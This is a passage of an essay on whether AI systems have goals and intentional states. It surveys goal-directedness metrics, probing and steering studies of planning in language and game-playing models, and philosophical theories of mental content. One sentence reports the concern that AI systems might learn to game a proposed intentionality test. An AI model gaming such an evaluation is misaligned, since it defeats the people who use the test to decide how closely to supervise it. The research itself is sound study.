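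Here π is the system's actual policy, and U is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it meets the candidate goal. The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D is the set of variables a decision directly depends on, such as what the system has observed, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Π_U is a set of model policies. For each average utility the system could reach, the set contains the most random policy that reaches it, so the only assumptions behind each model are a goal and a degree of competence. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The formula takes the accuracy of the model that best predicts the system's decisions and subtracts the accuracy of uniform guessing.

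Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. The mouse knows which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. Utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if not. For a single choice like this, a model policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how consistently it picks the better option. With β = ln 2, the weights are 2 for going towards the cheese and ½ for going away, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. This matches the mouse, and no other value of β predicts it better. Uniform guessing gives each side 0.5, so the score is

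0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats.

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. With two options, a mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable but scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. It finds the cheese only half the time, so the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its choices no better than guessing. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, because MacDermott and colleagues count consistently avoiding an outcome as goal-directed too. They mention that anyone who dislikes this result could make such scores negative.

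MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss thermostats, but their formula applies to them. Suppose the room is always either too cold or too warm when the thermostat makes a decision, and utility is +1 if it switches the heater the right way and −1 if not. A thermostat that is always right scores ln 2 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. One that makes a mistake once in a hundred decisions scores

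0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64.

| System and candidate goal | Behaviour | Score per decision, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, getting the cheese | Chooses at random | 0 |
| Mouse, getting the cheese | Always turns left | 0 |
| Mouse, getting the cheese | Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Mouse, getting the cheese | Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Thermostat, the right temperature | Switches the right way 99% of the time | 0.64 |

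Scores also add up over decisions, so after a hundred decisions this thermostat would score about 64, far above a mouse that chose perfectly once. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. The thermostat's high score makes sense under that interpretation, because there is overwhelming evidence that thermostats do not switch at random. The score does not measure how much of a mind a system has.

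MacDermott and colleagues tested their score in a small simulated world where an agent had to cross a grid from one top corner to the other without stepping off a cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three, because more policies meet an easier goal, which makes success weaker evidence. When an algorithm searched for whatever utility function best predicted the behaviour, the score for the three-square goal rose to 33.6. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described its behaviour better. Behaviour can therefore provide evidence about which goal to attribute as well as whether to attribute one.

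The goals an observer attributes to a system depend on which outcomes the observer measures. With a flexible enough set of utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative. An observer can also miss a real goal by not measuring the variable it concerns. The researchers add that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. They say that examining a system's internal workings might avoid some of these problems.

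### Separating goals from ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might go the wrong way 20% of the time while doing its best to reach the cheese. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) gives it the same score as a mouse with a perfect sense of smell and less interest in cheese. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for AI, since an agent that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal.

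Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the system's abilities − random performance).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring would let it average 18 cm, and it actually averages 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if those abilities are too limited for a perfect result.

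Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately to find out how well a model's abilities would allow it to do the whole task. In the tower task, a model could measure blocks any number of times, but each reading had a random error of around 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its error. They then simulated building 10,000 towers, with errors of that size, by always picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average result gave the best performance possible with the model's measuring skill.

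The other three tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. In one, the model was given the heights and only had to find the best division. In the next, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. In the last, it was not given the heights, so it had to measure, plan and build. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

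Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, even though no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The clearest failure was in measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built suboptimal towers without taking any more.

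A low goal-directedness score did not simply mean poor performance. No model built the towers perfectly when the environment interfered, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness there because they built about as well as when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built nearly perfectly in isolation but no better than the others in the full task. The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to organise the task themselves, so the length of the text did not explain most of the gap in performance.

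The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Everitt and colleagues then added encouraging or discouraging statements to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse, but encouragement did not bring it close to full use of its abilities.

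These results make it possible to attribute goals to language models more precisely, but they don't show that the models literally have goals. The scores cover only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times, so a model that stops early might be pursuing a different goal effectively. A working thermostat should also score 1 by this formula, higher than most of the language models, because it uses all of its very limited ability.

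### Objections to measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that no such measurement can be objective. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example.

In one example, the grid contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering cannot be distinguished from pursuing it, and any agent seems to be directed at anything it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This reply is weak, because a score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, and that can be true of every behaviour.

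But a hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid for cheese also gets 0 for the goal of finding it. Beliefs and desires can be about things that do not exist, so a measure that requires the system to affect the outcome will miss some of the clearest cases of intentionality. MacDermott and colleagues recommend studying behaviour under interventions, and an experimenter could do this by putting cheese in the grid and seeing whether the mouse takes it. No such test is possible when a system is searching for something that could never exist.

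In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer models the situation. If utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, both directions are equally good and the score is again 0. If it also depends on how quickly the mouse gets there, one direction may be better and the score may be positive. They are right that the answer varies with the model, but the two models concern different goals, and it isn't surprising that a mouse could have one without the other.

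The objection from granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or an end to its hunger. It may want the cheese now or only want to secure it for later. Experimenters can rule out some of these possibilities by changing the cheese or delaying the meal, but they can always describe a more specific goal that fits everything they have seen. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues strengthens the objection. If a system's actions affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the system always scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards that state as towards the outcome. A mouse that can get cheese only by standing on a certain square will therefore seem at least as intent on standing there as on getting the cheese.

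People's desires are indeterminate in similar ways. Someone who orders a coffee may be unable to say whether they want coffee, caffeine or a break from work, but we would still say they want something. Dennett would accept the indeterminacy, as he did when he denied that there must be a fact about whether Jones believes he is seeing a horse. Someone who thinks that states with original intentionality have exact contents cannot accept it so easily, and would conclude from the objection that behaviour alone will never reveal what an AI system's states are about.

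In the last example, two mice smell the same cheese, and each mouse's best move depends on the other's. The causal diagram therefore contains a loop, which the standard method does not allow. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can model such situations, but the calculations quickly become too large. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this limits the method, since AI agents increasingly work alongside people and other agents. However, a goal may be present even where nobody can compute a score for it. They acknowledge this possibility, saying that the failure may show only that the modelling framework is inadequate.

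They conclude that a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself, and they recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations. This conclusion is stronger than their examples support. List could accept that every score depends on a model and still treat a good fit across many models and situations as evidence about the system. But the examples do refute the idea that goals can be inferred directly from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* likewise reports that there is no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems.

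### Functional intentionality and accountability

Lawyers and regulators may not need to wait for one. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring "functional intentionality", by which they mean a pattern of behaviour and explicitly not consciousness. Their purpose is to decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. The term is closer to intention than to aboutness, because its five dimensions come from the criteria that courts and philosophers use to infer that someone meant to do something:

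- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating later consequences
- volition, or starting actions that nobody prompted
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence, or a consistent fit between means and ends

Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on each dimension, and the average would place it at one of five levels, from level 0 (below 1) to level 4 (3.6 or more). A hypothetical system that drafts contracts, proposes clauses and revises them without being asked scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that a lawyer should then have to approve its key clauses. Developers could lower a system's level by design, for instance by limiting its memory to reduce temporal commitment. Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has yet validated the test and that systems might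 learn to game it.

This scale would separate a language-model agent from a thermostat better than MEG does, since a thermostat doesn't anticipate events or initiate anything unprompted. But it does so by counting more kinds of behaviour, and it leaves open whether any internal state is about anything. That may not be a problem for legal purposes. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has always treated intent as a tool for assigning responsibility. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man claimed he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm, but the court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds of their own.

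Gervais and Nay conclude that courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes while holding people responsible for it. They look for the signs from which courts already infer intent, such as persistence. In one experiment, they asked an agent to set up a web server and introduced failures, including missing software and corrupted settings, to see whether it would keep trying new approaches. They mention Searle's view that computers have at most derived intentionality, and reply that the law has never required intent to be "original". A legal finding of intent, however well justified, would therefore not be evidence that a machine has original intentionality.

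### Do thermostats have beliefs?

In a 1979 paper, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said that a simple thermostat can have three beliefs, namely that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. In his account it has no other beliefs, not even about whether it has beliefs. McCarthy granted that nobody needs this description to understand thermostats, but he thought it was legitimate, and compared calling a thermostat intentional to including 1 or 2 in the number system. He also thought that a simple case makes it clearer what attributing a belief involves.

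Searle, best known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding, took McCarthy's claim about thermostats as a refutation of the whole approach. In his view, a theory of mind has to explain what distinguishes things with minds from things without them, and he thought it obvious that people have beliefs and thermostats do not. If a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense as people, he argued, then a stomach or a hurricane might too, and the word "mental" would no longer distinguish anything.

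The charge that Dennett's theory makes everything mental is partly unfair, because the theory excludes lecterns and stones. But it does attribute beliefs to thermostats, and perhaps to toilet tanks. Searle treats the claim that thermostats lack beliefs as a fact that any theory must be consistent with, whereas McCarthy treats it as a prejudice that a good theory might correct, so the example alone will not settle their disagreement.

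Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition that makes the disagreement easier to resolve. An intentional description should unify facts that a single mechanism does not already unify. Bennett describes a thermostat as noticing that the room is colder than 65 degrees, preferring 65, and switching the heating on because it believes this will warm the room. This description adds nothing, because a single mechanism already unifies everything the thermostat does. He contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A purely physiological account is unlikely to find anything that these behaviours share with one another but not with the animal's other behaviour. The intentional description unifies them as ways of getting food.

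Language-model agents meet Bennett's condition much better than thermostats do. An agent repairing a calendar program might read an error message, search the code, write a new test or look up how computers store dates. The only thing that seems to unite these actions is that they all help with the repair. This is the best behavioural support for the argument from goals, and it explains why the intentional description of such agents feels so natural. It does not make their intentionality self-evident, because people have to observe the agents to find out that the condition is met.

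A high MEG score also doesn't guarantee that the agent contains a state about its goal. Over three moves from cell A, the corridor program that searches for the exit behaves identically to the stored table that lists "right" for every cell, so both get the maximum MEG score of 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But only the search program has a part that specifies the exit. Bennett and List could both exclude the table as too simple to need an intentional description. However, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a much larger version, a machine with a sensible reply stored for every possible conversation. It would be as predictable from the intentional stance as a person is, but it would only be looking up its answers.

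Nobody could build Block's machine, because with 100,000 possible tokens, a table covering every text of just 20 tokens would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real system that behaves flexibly in so many situations must therefore have a more compact internal organisation that produces the behaviour. That organisation may include representations of goals, or it may be a collection of shortcuts that happen to work in the situations people have tried, and we cannot tell which from behaviour that fits both.

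## Evidence of goals and plans inside language models

We can distinguish the two corridor programs by examining their internals, though not by observing their behaviour. Changing the search program's goal test sends its counter somewhere else, but no single entry in the stored table has this effect when changed. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly distinguishes the mere appearance of a goal in AI systems and living things from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information", and proposes intervening on the system to tell them apart.

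Nobody knows in advance which of a language model's billions of numbers to change, so researchers first look for information about a goal or plan, then alter it to see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

### Probing and intervention

A language model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, which later layers use. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a stated fact off them. To find out whether the activations contain the location of a goal, for example, researchers run the model on many grids, record its activations and label each record with the true location. They train the probe on most of the records and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

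p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the results into a probability for each possible answer. This training does not change the language model.

A powerful enough probe may work out the answer itself from other information in the activations, so its success doesn't prove that the model had computed it. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe small, or by comparing it with one that receives only the raw input. But even when the model has computed the information, it may not use it in what it does next. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, even though the task requires no planning.

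Interventions are a stronger test. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If those activations control the behaviour, the output should change to suit the input they came from. In steering, researchers add a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations. For instance, the vector might distinguish lines rhyming with "pain" from lines rhyming with "sick". Both methods need controls, because any large enough change will disrupt a network.

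### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests with both methods. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It receives a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position. It chooses one move at a time and has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The model attempted each grid ten times, and the researchers used a standard search algorithm to find the best routes for comparison.

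The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always moved optimally when there were no walls, but did so only 66.6% of the time in the mazes. The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, and found no statistically significant change in performance. A model that had only learned to head in fixed directions, such as right and down, would have done worse on the altered grids.

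In another test, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The behaviour is consistent with a second goal competing with the one in the prompt, but also with a habit that involves no goal.

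The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had reasoned in writing, and again after the reasoning, just before it chose a move. They trained probes to use these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as the agent's position, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe classified only 39.1% of squares correctly, while a small neural network reached 75.7%. The activations therefore seem to contain the information in a form that takes some computation to extract, which makes it harder to rule out that the probe worked out part of the layout itself.

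The resulting map was blurred. The probe labelled the true goal square correctly 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was, on average, less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. The probe did worse at finding walls.

Another probe had to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The researchers designed it this way so that it could not guess each move from the one it had just predicted. These are the results for the map, for the distance to the goal and for the best version of the plan probe:

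| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What each square contains | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| The next five moves, all of them right | 7.3% correct | Lower |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time and the next five about 0.1% of the time. The five-move baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line, so a probe that predicts the same move five times will sometimes be right. As the model reasons, its activations seem to lose some information about the map and the longer plan and gain information about the immediate decision.

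The researchers also checked the model's moves against the decoded map, where 82.5% were optimal on average. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. They conclude that many of the errors came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. We explain it the same way when someone trying to get home takes a wrong turning. But on an open grid two of the four moves often shorten the route, so some mistaken moves will look right on an inaccurate map by chance. About 87% of the model's moves were also optimal on the real grid, more than on the decoded map, which is odd if the decoded map guided them. The researchers attribute this to having reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the map accounted for more of the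 moves, although extra candidates would also make more moves count as correct by chance.

The interventions gave weaker evidence than the probes. The researchers made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that required different moves because the agent or the goal was in a different position, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did, both at the tokens that described the grid and at the token just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed at the grid tokens is much like giving it a different grid, and replacing everything just before the answer is close to replacing the answer. The experiment therefore confirms that the move depends on where the agent and the goal are, which was already clear from the behaviour, but it does not show that the model uses the map the probes decoded.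 The researchers suspect that changing one layer is not enough because the relevant information is spread across several.

### Plans in game-playing networks

The evidence that networks use their plans is much better for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

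The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from only the activations for a given square, which way a box would next leave that square, if one ever did, and from which direction the player would next enter it. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, which suggests that the network had computed the answers itself. Together the predictions traced routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting.

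A linear probe has a vector for each answer it can give, so Bush and colleagues could use the same vectors to change the network's plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. The researchers then added the vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to the start of the long route. An attempt counted as successful only if the network took the long route and also solved the puzzle, so the successful interventions changed the route without destroying the network's ability to reach the goal. The researchers succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts to change the player's route, depending on which layer they changed, and in 56% to 81% of attempts to change a box's route. With random vectors of similar size, the average success rate was at most 34%.

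Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that probes were unnecessary in a very similar network. The network stores information in channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. In some of these, called path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, compared with only 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

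Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how the network builds a plan. Certain weights extend a route by one square at a time. When the route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so a different route can replace it. This explanation was good enough to guide a repair, which is rare for explanations of neural networks. When the researchers strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

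Unlike the corridor table, which stores a move for each position, these networks construct a route, revise it and follow it. Their goal is harder to locate than their plan. Some channels mark where the targets are, but the aim of getting boxes onto the targets seems to be built into the weights that start routes there, much as the desired water level is built into the float of a toilet tank.

### Planning a rhyme

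A rhyming couplet can be used to test whether a language model plans ahead. The model produces one token at a time, so it could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme first. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing the word "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed as well as the end.

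The researchers also inserted planned words into 25 other poems, and the model used the inserted word in 70% of cases. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports this figure and adds that the intervention worked only at the line break. It also reports that the researchers had found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment on the same model because its weights are not public. Several groups have since looked for the same kind of planning in open models.

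Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and it must also shape the words that lead up to it, which they call backward planning. Their simplest test involves only a noun and the article before it. Models had to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to say "accountant" must first choose "an" over "a".

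To look for the planned noun, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break part of a model's activity into features. Ideally each feature responds to one concept, and researchers name it after the texts that activate it most. In the 14-billion-parameter model in the open Qwen-3 family, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. When the researchers set such features to zero, the models got worse at choosing "an". When the researchers multiplied the features by five, models that had chosen wrongly did much better. The two smallest models always chose "a".

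When writing couplets, the same models planned forward but hardly planned backward. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme often changed the last word of the second line. It also changed the earlier words in that line, but the changed words made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did.

Maar and colleagues got more positive results with 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They made steering vectors by subtracting a model's average activations on lines with one rhyme from its average activations on lines with another. Adding a vector at one token at the end of the first line usually changed the rhyme of the second. For instance, a version of Gemma2 replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words in the second line led to the new rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second,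 then had each model fill in the missing word. The models supplied the new rhyme about as often as they supplied the original rhyme for lines written without steering, and that rate was above chance in every model.

A difference between the two groups' tests may explain some of their disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place while the model chose the last word, and in their main comparison they also kept steering the model. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, either of which could hide a small effect of the words in between.

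Where an intervention works also affects how strongly it suggests planning. In most models, Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme only by intervening at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is much like changing the word itself, so a model that then rhymes with "fear" instead of "fright" may just be attending to a different word when it reaches the end of the second line. The line break isn't a word to rhyme with, so a successful intervention there is better evidence that the model has computed something about the second line in advance.

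*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probing with patching at the line break in rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three open families, probes predicted the coming rhyme far better from activations at the line break than from those at the tokens just after it. Ma and Rui then copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme into the line break, in all layers at once. This changed the rhyme in 67% of attempts with Gemma-3-27B, but in no more than 7% with any of the other 13 models, which kept relying on the rhyme word itself. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there, a possibility that a probe alone cannot rule out.

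Jacopin found similar results in two smaller models. Intervening on the rhyme worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, but had no effect at the line break. A decision made that late involves little planning. But all of these open models are small by current standards, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, as did Maar and colleagues. The negative results are therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that now run as agents.

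### Stored goals and the argument from goals

Behaviour alone establishes the first premise of the argument from goals in the weaker sense of "goal-directed". Internal evidence bears on the stronger sense, which requires the system to represent its goal. The Sokoban networks store plans that guide their actions, and some language models have internal states that correspond to a word they have not yet written and that influence the words before it. A planned word is a modest goal, though, since the model achieves it by the end of the line. The experiments on GPT-OSS-20B found readable information about the kind of goal a user gives an agent, such as reaching a square, but did not show that the model uses it.

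Evidence supports the stronger version of the premise for some systems, and may eventually support it for many more. This version is not self-evident, because researchers needed probes, transcoders and thousands of test runs to find that evidence, and the obvious reading of the probe results was wrong for most of Ma and Rui's models.

Suppose researchers do find a state in an agent that corresponds to its goal, and changing this state reliably sends the agent to a different square. The agent would pass the test that the search program passed and the table failed. But a thermostat also passes it, because turning the dial from 20°C to 22°C makes the room warmer. An intervention can show which behaviour a state controls. A critic who thinks the dial setting is about temperature only for the people who use it can still say the same about the agent's state.

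The names that researchers give to features raise a similar problem. Hanna and Ameisen call a feature "accountant" because of the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. The feature could still be about accountants, about the word "accountant" or about nothing at all. When models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la" before a noun such as "pulpo", the features Hanna and Ameisen found responded to the noun's English equivalent, so these features are not tied to the Spanish word. But a feature that links "pulpo" with "octopus" could connect two words without being about an animal. Choosing between those descriptions requires a theory of what makes a state about one thing rather than another.

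## Whether pursuing a goal gives internal states their meaning

Four philosophical theories explain in physical terms what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Goals play a different part in each, so the theories differ in how much they support the second premise of the argument from goals, that whatever is directed at a goal has states about that goal.

| Theory | A state is about something if... | What a goal contributes |
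|---|---|---|
| Informational | it carries information about that thing | Nothing |
| Causal | that thing causes it in the right way or, for a desire, it tends to bring that thing about | The result that the desire tends to cause |
| Structural | it belongs to a set of states whose relations mirror relations in the world, and the system relies on the match | A standard of success, which helps to pick out the match that matters |
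| Teleosemantic | it has a function that involves that thing | A standard of success, and therefore of error |

Other philosophers think that aboutness is basic, or that it depends on conscious experience. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein mostly leave those views aside because it is hard to tell whether an AI system could satisfy them. They argue that language models meet key conditions of all four theories in the table.

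### Information and causes

On a loose definition, smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely where there is smoke. Under Dretske's stricter definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is certain to be so, given the state and some background conditions. Neither definition mentions goals, so an informational theory gives the second premise no support. Smoke has no goals, and an agent's states can carry information about many things the agent isn't pursuing.

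Language models easily meet the informational condition. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from Othello, a two-player game played with black and white discs on a 64-square board. The training data included no rules and no picture of the board. The model learned to give legal moves a high probability, even though there are far too many possible games to memorise. The researchers then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

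To check that the probes had not simply computed the board themselves, the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a disc on the model's supposed internal board. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could produce that arrangement of discs. The model also did equally well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

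Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe later evidence that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, instead of one consistent procedure. They add that there is no evidence that it plays out future moves on its internal board to find a way to win. This isn't surprising, since it was trained to predict the next move, not to win. If Othello-GPT has a goal at all, the goal is accurate prediction. The states that the probes found are useful for that goal, but they seem to be about the board rather than about prediction.

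Causal theories do better at connecting goals with what internal states are about. On Fodor's version, a thought is about zebras because zebras cause thoughts of that kind. A mule with painted stripes can cause one too, but only because zebras do, so Fodor can count the thought the mule causes as a mistake. For desires, the causation runs the other way. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that someone's desire for ice cream this morning represents ice cream because it tends to cause them to eat some, even though the ice cream they will eat tonight did not cause the desire.

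A causal theory looks promising for the second premise because a goal-directed process by definition tends to bring about its result, but the theory needs some further way to pick out the effect that a desire is about. A desire for ice cream also tends to produce a dirty spoon, which nobody wants, and a desire for a two-ton diamond produces no such diamond. The theory also needs a particular state that does the causing. In the stored corridor policy, no single entry brings the counter to the exit, because that takes the whole table.

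Researchers also disagree about whether language models have the right causal links to the world. Cats affect a text-only model indirectly, by causing people to write about them in text that then shapes the model. Goldstein and Levinstein think a long chain like this may be enough. People today are likewise linked to Aristotle only through texts and testimony. One difficulty is that people often write about things that are absent, false or fictional, so a word can appear without the thing it names being present.

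### Matching the structure of the world

A map is about a region partly because the arrangement of its symbols mirrors the arrangement of the places. According to structural theories, internal states get their meaning in the same way. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be strongly connected. In several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal before it sets off.

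*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes comparable evidence from models trained only on text. When researchers gave these models prompts that mentioned colours, similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match with a standard chart of perceived colour was modest but statistically significant.

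But matches like this are easy to find. Activity in a frog's brain could by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, and it still wouldn't be about asteroids. Williams therefore adds two conditions. The system's processing must respond to the relations between its internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the thing in question.

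A goal helps in interpreting a system's internal states because nothing counts as success without a task. If a rat's task is to reach food in a maze, a match between its internal states and the maze's layout can explain why it succeeds, while a match with an arrangement of asteroids cannot. But the task only helps to choose between matches that already exist. A torpedo that turns towards the sound of a ship can pursue the ship without containing anything like a map of the sea, so pursuing a goal does not guarantee that a system has any internal structure to interpret.

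Some experiments suggest that language models rely on such structures. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, whose work Williams discusses, found that a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital by adding a particular vector to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing a question about another country, the answer often shifted towards that country's capital, such as Beijing for China, though the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. When Chen and colleagues moved models' activations away from the values that corresponded to a city's real coordinates, the models got worse at naming the city's country.

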